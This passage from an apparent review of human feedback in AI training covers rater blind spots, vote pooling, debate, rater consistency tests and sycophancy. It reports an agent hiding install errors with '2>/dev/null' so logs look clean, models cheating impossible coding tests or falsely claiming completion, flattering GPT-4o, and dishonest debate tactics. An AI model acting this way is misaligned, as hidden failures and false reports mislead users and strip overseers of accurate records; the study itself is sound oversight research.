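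### Raters who see only part of what happened

Cut-off passages hid information from the reward model. When an AI agent works on a computer, it is often the rater who lacks information, because the agent may run hundreds of commands and the rater sees a summary or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in this case. They assume that the rater is reasonable and judges each run by the reward it probably earned, given what was visible:

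$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o_A] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o_B])\big)$$

Here $G$ is the true total reward of a run, $o_A$ and $o_B$ are what the rater sees of the two runs, and β is the rationality parameter. The expected values depend on what the rater believes about the parts of the runs they didn't see. Ordinary training treats the rater's estimate as the true reward.

The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The second installation may fail. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to its command to discard any error message, and the log then looks as if the agent had never tried. Suppose not trying is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user would rather know about a failure. Suppose also that the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding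 a failure.

| What the agent did | What the log shows | True reward | Rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried and failed openly | An error | −5 | −5 |
| Tried, failed and hid the error | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| Didn't try | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

Hiding the error is the worst outcome for the user, but it looks better than an honest failure. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same with or without the trick, so the agent loses nothing by always using it. If $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, the trick pays whenever the rater's suspicion is below

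$$\frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure. Policies trained in simulation switched to honest logging exactly where the formula predicts. Adding more raters wouldn't help, because they would all be reading the same log.

A rater who strongly suspects hidden failures can also teach the policy to make worse choices. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should leave it alone, and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The rater then values a silent log at −5.4, and the policy learns to attempt the installation because even a visible failure scores higher. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when a policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. In another of their examples, the agent prints a long log that the user doesn't want, to prove that an installation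 worked. They call the opposite problem, when a policy looks better by making the rater overestimate it, deceptive inflation. They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters see, and training on their feedback produces a suboptimal policy, that policy must show at least one of the two problems compared with the optimal one. The result also covers direct preference optimisation.

One remedy is to include the rater's beliefs in the training formula. In four simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong action, this correction led to the right one in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. It failed in the example above because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent uses the trick. No number of comparisons can therefore show how much the rater would object to the trick when the installation succeeds. The method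 also requires the developer to know what raters believe about things they can't see, which is difficult. A simpler remedy is to record errors somewhere the agent can't redirect them, and to have raters judge a sample of runs with access to the full record.

### Research tasks with no clear test

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is about research judgements that nobody can check by looking up a fact, such as whether a set of experiments shows that the next AI system is safe. Reasonable experts may disagree about these judgements, or they may all be wrong in the same way, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the ether that was supposed to carry light.

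The paper argues that training on approval makes this worse, because it removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. This can happen quickly. Suppose 90% of wrong papers contain an obvious error, which reviewers miss 10% of the time, and the other 10% contain a subtle one, which they miss 80% of the time. The false positive rate is then 17%. Of the wrong papers that reviewers approve, 47% contain a subtle error. A second panel, exactly as good as the first, would approve 43% of the wrong papers that the first panel approved.

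Having many papers doesn't solve the problem either. If copies of one model write ten papers that all rely on the same mistaken assumption, the papers will seem to confirm one another. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. The paper warns that in AI safety, the correction might come only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and its strength depends on how much of an agent's training relies on approval instead of tests. The paper says that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. It cites results published by the developers in 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished. But the testers could catch this behaviour because they knew in advance that the tasks were impossible, and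 they would not know this about an open research question.

To study the problem, researchers need tasks that are hard for the rater but have a known answer. The paper suggests questions that only a specialist can settle, and research projects that finished after the model's training data ends.

### Pooling votes

The simplest remedy is to ask more people. If each of five raters is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is

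$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

| Chance that one rater is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

As with the length bias, pooling raters' judgments makes the result worse when raters are wrong more often than right. In Wen's experiment, raters approved 70% of the wrong answers from a model trained with Chatbot Arena votes. If their errors were independent and every wrong answer were equally convincing, a majority vote of five raters would have approved about 84% of them.

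An average accuracy of 70% doesn't guarantee the results in the top row, because raters may do well on most questions and badly on a few. Suppose they average 70% by being right 85% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 25% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer is more convincing. A majority vote of five raters is then right on 97% of the ordinary questions and 10% of the deceptive ones, or 76% overall. Adding more raters barely helps, because a very large panel would get every ordinary question right and every deceptive one wrong, for 75% overall. So a developer should measure accuracy separately for each kind of question before paying for more votes. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help on the deceptive questions if raters feel sure of the wrong answer.

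### Letting raters talk

A majority vote also discards what the minority knows. Suppose a program has a bug that each rater has a 30% chance of finding. With five raters, a majority will find it only 16% of the time, but at least one will find it 83% of the time. If a rater who finds the bug can show the others an input on which the program fails, the group should get the answer right.

Discussion has the greatest advantage over voting when one person can prove the answer to the others. On a question of legal interpretation, such proof may not exist, and the most confident person may persuade the group. AISI notes that discussion can have outsized effects on a group's accuracy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* mentions the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting experts' opinions over several rounds, as one way to improve human judgement, but says that better judgement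 alone will probably not be enough.

A developer who tries having people discuss an answer should record each person's private verdict first. Otherwise nobody can tell whether five people found the same error or one person found it and the other four agreed. The private verdicts also show how often a discussion turned a correct majority into a wrong one.

### More time and more knowledge

Raters with three minutes per passage might do better with more time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people about 20 minutes per question. They recruited 106 freelancers for 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first gave their own guess. They then read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and checked it online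 without using AI.

People who received no further help got 74% of their final answers right, at a cost of 17.50 US dollars per question. They would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers, 75% of which were right. Their own research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias here, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Raters who have just read a fluent argument for option A will probably search for evidence about A, and may stop once they find some. Having raters write down their own answer before they see the AI's should help, but these participants did that too. Hiding the AI's answer until raters have done their research would be a stronger measure, but it is possible only when the question makes sense without the answer, which rules out tasks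 like reviewing a program.

The more often an AI system is right, the harder it is for a rater to beat blind acceptance, which is another reason checking added so little. If the system is right 75% of the time, the rater must reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. If it is right 95% of the time, the ratio must exceed 19. A careful rater who catches half of the errors but also rejects 3% of the right answers would fall short of 95% accuracy overall. Such a rater is still much more useful for training a reward model than someone who accepts everything, so the developer should look at the approval rates for right and wrong answers as well as overall accuracy.

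Expert knowledge helps, perhaps because experts already know some of the answers rather than because they are better at checking arguments. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model did worse. They also found that a simple strategy could explain part of the success, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. Someone who knows 20% of the answers and accepts a 75%-accurate model on the rest will score 80% without checking anything, assuming the model is equally accurate on the questions that person knows and the ones they don't. This advantage disappears once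 the model can correctly answer every question the rater can.

A review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite, fits this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

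Checking did help in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where raters worked mostly on objective pairs and could look up facts or run code. But Recchia's team had rewritten many of their questions so that searching for the exact wording would not find the answer.

### Help from another AI

If raters search for the wrong things, an AI system could suggest better ones. Half of Recchia's freelancers also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same GPT-4 model that had written the answer. For the Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, the list included looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options. Where GPT-4's answer was wrong, specialists judged that at least one item on each list was likely to lead a non-specialist in a useful direction.

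People who had the lists got 73% of the questions right, which was not significantly different from the 74% for those without them (p = 0.19). Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. The other 39, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each right answer, did not show this effect, so it may have been due to chance or motivation. Often fewer than half of the suggestions were useful, and a rater who checks six of them and finds that four support the answer may feel reassured.

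Over-reliance, which psychologists call automation bias, is the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct and to pay too little attention to contrary evidence. A developer can measure it by checking how often raters follow the assistant when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is to ignore good advice, and AISI asks which mistake people tend to make when they judge AI systems. The answer could well depend on how often the assistant has been right so far, so a trial in which it is wrong half the time is a poor guide to how raters will behave when it is wrong one time in twenty.

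### Arguments for both sides

Another kind of help is having the AI argue against itself. Recchia and colleagues tested a short version of this in a separate study with 192 people from Prolific. Everyone answered four questions, talked to a language model about each one and then answered again. The model's first answer was right for three of the four. Half the participants also read an argument for each option before the conversation.

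People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after the conversation, still significantly below the model's 75%. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less far. Someone who began 50% confident in the model's answer would have moved on average to about 82% when it was right and 69% when it was wrong.

Reading both arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer, and they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the planned tests showed no significant benefit. The improvement on the model's mistakes was significant (p < 0.001), but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that test. That improvement is still the most encouraging result in either study for a developer who mainly wants a lower false positive rate.

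People's success at reaching right answers with the help of an unreliable model may not carry over to better models. In 72 conversations, people ended up with the right answer although the model's first answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's answers or pieced the right answer together by asking in different ways. A model whose wrong answers were consistent would give them fewer such clues.

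In a full debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers over several rounds, and a person picks the winner. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw. Some experiments compare debate with a single adviser whom the researchers assign to the wrong side half the time. A judge who always accepts the advice is then right only half the time, which makes debate look better by comparison. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose its side, debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy, according to Recchia and colleagues, but it did help when the adviser had chosen wrongly. The judges in that experiment were weak language models, but Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern in people.

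Human trials at OpenAI in 2020 revealed two ways for a dishonest debater to win. One was to use ambiguous words and shift their meaning when challenged. The researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, proposed a form of cross-examination to counter this, but AISI notes that more recent human experiments have not used it. The other was to make an argument so long and complicated that it had to contain a mistake, but the honest debater couldn't find it in the time available. A newer form of debate is meant to avoid this second problem under certain conditions. AISI says the case for it is theoretical so far and is asking researchers to test it with people.

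## Testing whether a rater's judgements are stable

A developer can test whether a rater's judgement is stable by showing the same person the same item again. This works even when there is no reference answer, such as when rating how funny a poem is or how harmful a borderline request is. If the judgement changes a lot, the original was a poor guide to what that person wants.

### Answers without opinions

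Survey researchers had met this problem by 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over a few years. On several issues, their earlier answers were only weakly related to their later ones. Converse concluded that many of them had answered without holding a view, a response called a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, explain that people may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

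A constructed preference, like those in the experiments with bets, rests on real considerations. Paul Slovic, who helped run those experiments, set out the general idea in a 1995 article. In an example from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose differently when they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they read that it has a 10% mortality rate. A non-attitude contains nothing to learn, but Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a constructed preference can be worth learning. For example, a rater who picks answer A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A.

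When raters judge the same pairs again, it is hard to tell whether they have firm preferences on some pairs and guess on the rest, or have a weaker preference on every pair. Suppose raters choose between two answers and repeat 68% of their choices on a second viewing. They may have had a firm preference on 36% of the pairs and guessed on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), or they may have leaned 80–20 on every pair (0.8² + 0.2²). A third viewing doesn't help, because both explanations predict that 52% of choices will be the same all three times. With a fourth, the predictions are 44% and 41%, which only a very large sample could separate. Researchers therefore have to read the answers and judge whether anyone could plausibly prefer one to the other.

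### Four tests

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest hiding the tests among a rater's ordinary work.

The simplest test is to repeat some items. One recommendation is to repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. Raters may remember and copy their earlier answer if the gap is short, or may have become better at the job if it is long. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compares labels that people gave to the same texts before and after the main work, so a changed label there may be an improvement. Changes can also follow a pattern. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then did it again months later. The expert cut the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Both sets of labels followed much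 the same sequence, offset by one step, so the expert was hardly labelling at random.

For comparisons, any reversal counts as a change, and the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also counted a switch to "about the same". Ratings need a threshold, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest allowing a difference of 15 points on a 100-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. The one-point allowance is lenient. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But 52% of repeats would pass if someone chose at random from all five scores, and 78% would pass if they chose at random from only the middle three. A developer should also report how many repeats match exactly.

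The wording test checks whether judgements change when the same question is phrased differently. "Is this response helpful?" could be paired with "Does this response assist the user effectively?", but pairing "Is this response accurate?" with "Is this response accurate and complete?" would add a criterion. Showing each version to different raters requires no extra judgements, but it mixes the effect of wording with differences between people. Having some raters judge both versions, days apart, separates the two better.

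Swapping the order of two answers reveals position habits that the repeat test misses. A rater who always picks the answer on the right will make the same choice each time a comparison is repeated, but will switch answers when the order is swapped. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters chose the second answer 5.1 percentage points more often than the first. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a habit or whether stronger models had written more of the second answers. Randomly ordering the answers would have distinguished between these explanations. A developer should also calculate this preference for each rater separately, because opposite habits cancel out in an average. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey respondents may favour either the first or the last option.

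Published tests that swap the order of the answers give very different results, partly because they measure different things. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) repeated 10% of its comparisons of answers in Indian languages with the order reversed, and more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. But each verdict seems to have been a majority of three votes, which would hide many individual changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. Different people judged the two orders, so those figures include ordinary disagreement between raters.

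To isolate the effect of order, the same rater should see some repeated comparisons in the original order and others with the two responses swapped. If 20% of choices change in the original order and 30% change after a swap, order accounts for about 10 percentage points.

Developers can test a rater's stability without repeating items by comparing judgements on related ones. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking raters this way because repeats take time and money. A rater's preferences may form a circle if they prefer A to B for clarity, B to C for accuracy and C to A for tone. But random choices in all three comparisons form a circle only a quarter of the time, so a rater with few circles may still be guessing fairly often. If raters give scores instead, a developer can compare a rater's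 scores on items that involve the same value, such as privacy, provided the items deserve similar scores.

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item later | Guessing, lapses of attention, weak preferences | Stable habits and misreadings |
| Reword the question | Judgements that depend on wording | A rater who never reads the wording |
| Swap the answers | A habit of choosing one side | A bias towards a feature of the answer, such as length |
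| Compare related items | Criteria that shift from item to item | The wrong criterion, applied every time |

### When raters mean different things by "helpful"

A rater can pass all four tests while answering a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. Suppose a user writes that their dog has died and asks what to do. One answer lists the practical steps and the other is mostly sympathy. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, the first will choose the list every time and the second will choose the sympathy, so each is consistent even though they always disagree.

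Ghafouri and colleagues use the term "measurement non-invariance" for cases where the same question measures different things in different people. This may have happened in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, where raters stayed close to their own earlier ratings but agreed poorly with one another about similarity of meaning (alpha = 0.329).

Differential item functioning, a method from educational testing, can help detect when groups of raters read a criterion differently. It compares people from different groups who have similar overall scores and looks for items on which the groups' scores differ. If two groups both give answers an average of 70, but one gives sympathetic answers 85 and the other gives them 55, the groups may be reading the criterion differently, or they may read it the same way but value sympathy differently. The developer has to ask raters to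 find out which, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 of them about how they interpret the criteria.

It also helps to ask raters separately about information and support instead of helpfulness. If they now agree on both, they saw the same qualities in the answers and differed only in what they counted as helpful. Clearer instructions can resolve that difference if it came from a misreading, but not if the raters have different values.

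### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgements in two existing datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,396 people talk to 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the raters the number. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues chose 150 prompts, most of them borderline, and had 100 people each rate all of them for harm from 0 to 100.

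Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model's measure of similarity to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM cases to 44 in which the same person had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as not reading the answer, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. In one case, a user typed "Hello", the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the user rated that reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They count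 this as a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

These examples show that a single rating can be nearly worthless, but not how common the problem is. Ghafouri and colleagues classified only inconsistent cases, so the 57% they call non-attitudes is a share of those 44 cases, and they acknowledge that it gives no information about the consistent ratings. They also used the type of content to decide on the category, which helps explain why they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. Three scores for one greeting make three pairs, so a single rater could account for 3 of the 44 cases.

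PRISM's design could also explain some of the gaps. People first saw up to four answers together, so a plain greeting might look good beside a broken reply and dull beside a lively one. They also had no number to aim for when they placed the slider, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of rating adds some noise to each person's scores. The whole task took about 70 minutes on average, so most repeats probably came within an hour or so. That makes the changes more surprising, but it also means PRISM can't show whether views last for weeks.

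The 19.9% figure includes many pairs that were not true repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 71 had non-identical answers, which a careful rater might well score differently. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM at the same similarity cutoff (54.9% of 43,933 pairs), and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.

A bigger problem with the PluriHarms figure is that all 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of those pairs to be equivalent. In the other four, they thought one prompt was more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail. Their breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater had scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Those raters were doing what they should, and the later analysis counts them as consistent. If we count only gaps of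 more than 15 points that were unexpected or went the wrong way, about 17% of the observations remain.

On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems scores of 100 and 0. But the average scores across all raters also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7. One request was for a way to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other was about maximising power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore be a reasonable response to what the wording implies.

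Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, using two reworded harm prompts. Two participants (about 13%) changed a score by at least 15 points. A better test would use dozens of rewordings that independent judges had accepted as equivalent.

### Are consistent raters more accurate or only stricter?

The most consequential claim in the paper is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Nobody in PluriHarms rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed another measure of consistency. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

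$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for as many of the rater's scores picked at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of a stable preference. They split the raters at the median ratio and found that the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

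They conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. But prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm, and Li's team deliberately included every level. A rater who scores each prompt on its merits will have a higher ratio than one who reacts only to the topic.

The ratio can also make a lenient rater look erratic when they are perfectly consistent. Suppose 20% of all prompts are harmless, 60% borderline and 20% flagrant. A strict rater always gives 0 to harmless prompts and 100 to everything else, while a lenient rater always gives 100 to flagrant prompts and 0 to everything else. In a theme with six borderline prompts and two flagrant ones, the strict rater gives all eight prompts 100, for a ratio of 0. The lenient rater gives six scores of 0 and two of 100, for a ratio of about 1.3, only because the theme contains prompts on both sides of that rater's threshold.

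Nobody has checked how much of the correlation comes from this effect. Until someone does, the result is stronger evidence that the low-ratio raters were stricter than that they were more accurate. Harm ratings have no reference answers to check the raters' accuracy against. Even on tasks that do have reference answers, a stable rater may be wrong, because the rater can fall for the same persuasive mistake twice.

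The published figure of 18.6% is also hard to interpret, because it appears to add together two separate counts of changed labels. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from all the raters, the label changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half therefore changed 11.3% of the labels.

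Any filter on the raters would flip some labels, because so many of the prompts are borderline. If 55 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, a random half of the 100 will reach the opposite majority about one time in six, with ties broken at random. The filter's effect should therefore be compared with the effects of choosing half the raters at random and choosing half for strictness alone.

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one. In their study, demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter may not remove any particular group. But it would remove many lenient people, and a policy trained on the remaining ratings could refuse more borderline requests.

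A developer who filters raters should do so by their consistency on true repeats, then check whether the average score has changed. If it has, the filter is changing the standard as well as reducing the noise. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a software package that combines each rater's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others, and lets the developer choose how to weight the two. Giving more weight to agreement with others penalises people with unusual tastes, but favouring self-agreement rewards raters who consistently misread the task.

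It also makes sense to check the items before blaming the raters. If most raters change their minds about the same greeting, the developer can drop it or ask only whether it is acceptable.

### Inattention and noise models

A simpler explanation for all these results is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remained among raters who passed attention checks, and that they varied with content and wording. Passing the checks is, on its own, weak evidence that a rater was attentive throughout. Li and colleagues used three checks and excluded the 8 people who failed any of them, but a rater who stops reading on one prompt in ten would pass all three 73% of the time.

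The variation with content is more convincing evidence. Only 5% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart on two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% on the reactor prompts. Careless clicks would affect both pairs, so they probably explain only a small part of the inconsistency on the reactor prompts.

Another objection is that reward models can already handle inconsistent judgements, because a developer can extend the Bradley–Terry model with parameters for each rater and item so that erratic raters count for less. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that different failures need different remedies: non-attitudes should be left out, constructed preferences need a better question, and errors in the task need a better form. They add that standard noise models are badly suited to inconsistency that leans towards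 permissive judgements.

The point about remedies is sound, because adding a parameter to a model can't fix a confusing question. The point about permissiveness is weaker, because a model can give each rater a strictness parameter, which would account for much of a steady difference between lenient and strict raters. But the model needs suitable data to separate strictness from noise, and most preference datasets contain no repeated judgements. Developers who rely on a richer noise model therefore still have a reason to collect them.

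### What the audit costs

Suppose a developer expects about 20% of judgements to change and wants to know the rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the repeats are independent, the number needed is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

At 50 cents per judgement, the price that Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example, this costs $123. But repeats from the same person are not independent, because some people are steadier than others. If each rater repeats $m$ items and the correlation within raters is $\rho$, the number needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With a correlation of 0.1, which is only a guess, the requirements are:

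| Repeats per rater | Raters | Total repeats | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 246 | 246 | $123 |
| 5 | 69 | 344 | $172 |
| 20 | 36 | 713 | $357 |

Repeats are therefore better spread over many raters. In the example from Ghafouri and colleagues, five raters judge 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. With the same correlation, those 500 repeats give only about as much information as 46 independent ones, and the margin of error is nearly 12 points when the result is generalised to a wider workforce.

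Decisions about individual raters need many repeats from each person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20, but a rater who makes the same choice on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which is too uncertain to justify dismissing anyone. With 100 repeats, as in their example, the margin shrinks to about 8 points either way.

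## Finding which features of an answer raters reward

Repeat tests and agreement statistics miss a bias that all the raters share, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. To find such a bias, a developer has to look at the answers and work out what the preferred ones have in common.

### Testing a suspected feature

A developer who already suspects that raters reward a feature can test this most directly by changing only that feature. Suppose someone pads 400 answers with repetition, and raters compare each padded answer with the original. Raters who cared only about content would choose the padded version no more than half the time. If they choose it 60% of the time, the padding raises an answer's Bradley–Terry score by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.61.

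*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test of this kind, on assertiveness. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up online, marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked about 60 answers in each style themselves.

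| Style of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although about a quarter of those answers contained an error. A reward model trained on their labels would learn to treat assertive answers as likely to be true.

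The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the test didn't isolate the effect of caution. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. Neither problem easily explains a gap as wide as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%. In a cleaner test, an editor would change only the phrases that express certainty, in both right and wrong answers. Confidence is a virtue in a right answer, so the test would show bias if confidence also raised approval of wrong answers, as persuasive writing did in Wen's experiment.

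Asking raters about accuracy separately doesn't fully prevent such effects. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different prompt. Crowdworkers marked these down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the whole answer and let it influence their other ratings.

### Agreement with the user

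In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing comparisons and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. All five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic.

The problem reached a much larger public in 2025 through a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users and agreed with them excessively (Findeis, 2026, *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*). OpenAI said that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. This is the company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not a controlled test, but it fits experiments described in *A Rational Analysis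 of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again.

Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, though. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with correct claims from agreement with incorrect ones in three public datasets. A language model classified each user claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. On the related question of whether an answer had agreed when it shouldn't have, the model matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

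The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers from a single model.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
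| Any claim | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters prefer agreement. That seems fair for Community Alignment, and for HH-RLHF, where the preference nearly disappears when the user is wrong about a moral question. But it understates the problem in Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement is largest in that case. Some of these groups may contain little more than 100 comparisons, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points, but Chatbot Arena's 23.4-point preference would still be well above zero.

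A modest preference can also have a large effect once a policy is trained to satisfy it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. If nothing else differed between the answers, being more agreeable would add about 0.35 to the reward, and the policy could gain this on every prompt where the user makes a claim.

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model on the verdicts of an AI judge. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's rubrics emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they de-emphasized them. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. In a separate test of 14 models, placing a user profile before the question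 raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without further training.

### Length and formatting

Findeis had an AI judge mark which answer in each pair showed more of a trait, for 40 traits, and compared the marks with people's choices. Each trait's score is roughly the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer had more of the trait, minus the percentage in which it had less. In 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024, the score was 17 for structured formatting, 16 for verbosity and 11 for factual correctness. A judge can see a difference in formatting at a glance, but two answers may be equally correct, or wrong in ways that neither the judge nor the voter noticed, so the lower score for correctness doesn't mean that voters cared less about it.

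Voters' preference for length depended on the task. Verbosity scored 20 for songwriting and 16 for résumés and cover letters, but −3 for professional emails, where voters preferred concise answers, so they probably weren't favouring longer text blindly. Hosking and colleagues had also found that quality scores rose with length only until the answers became repetitive.

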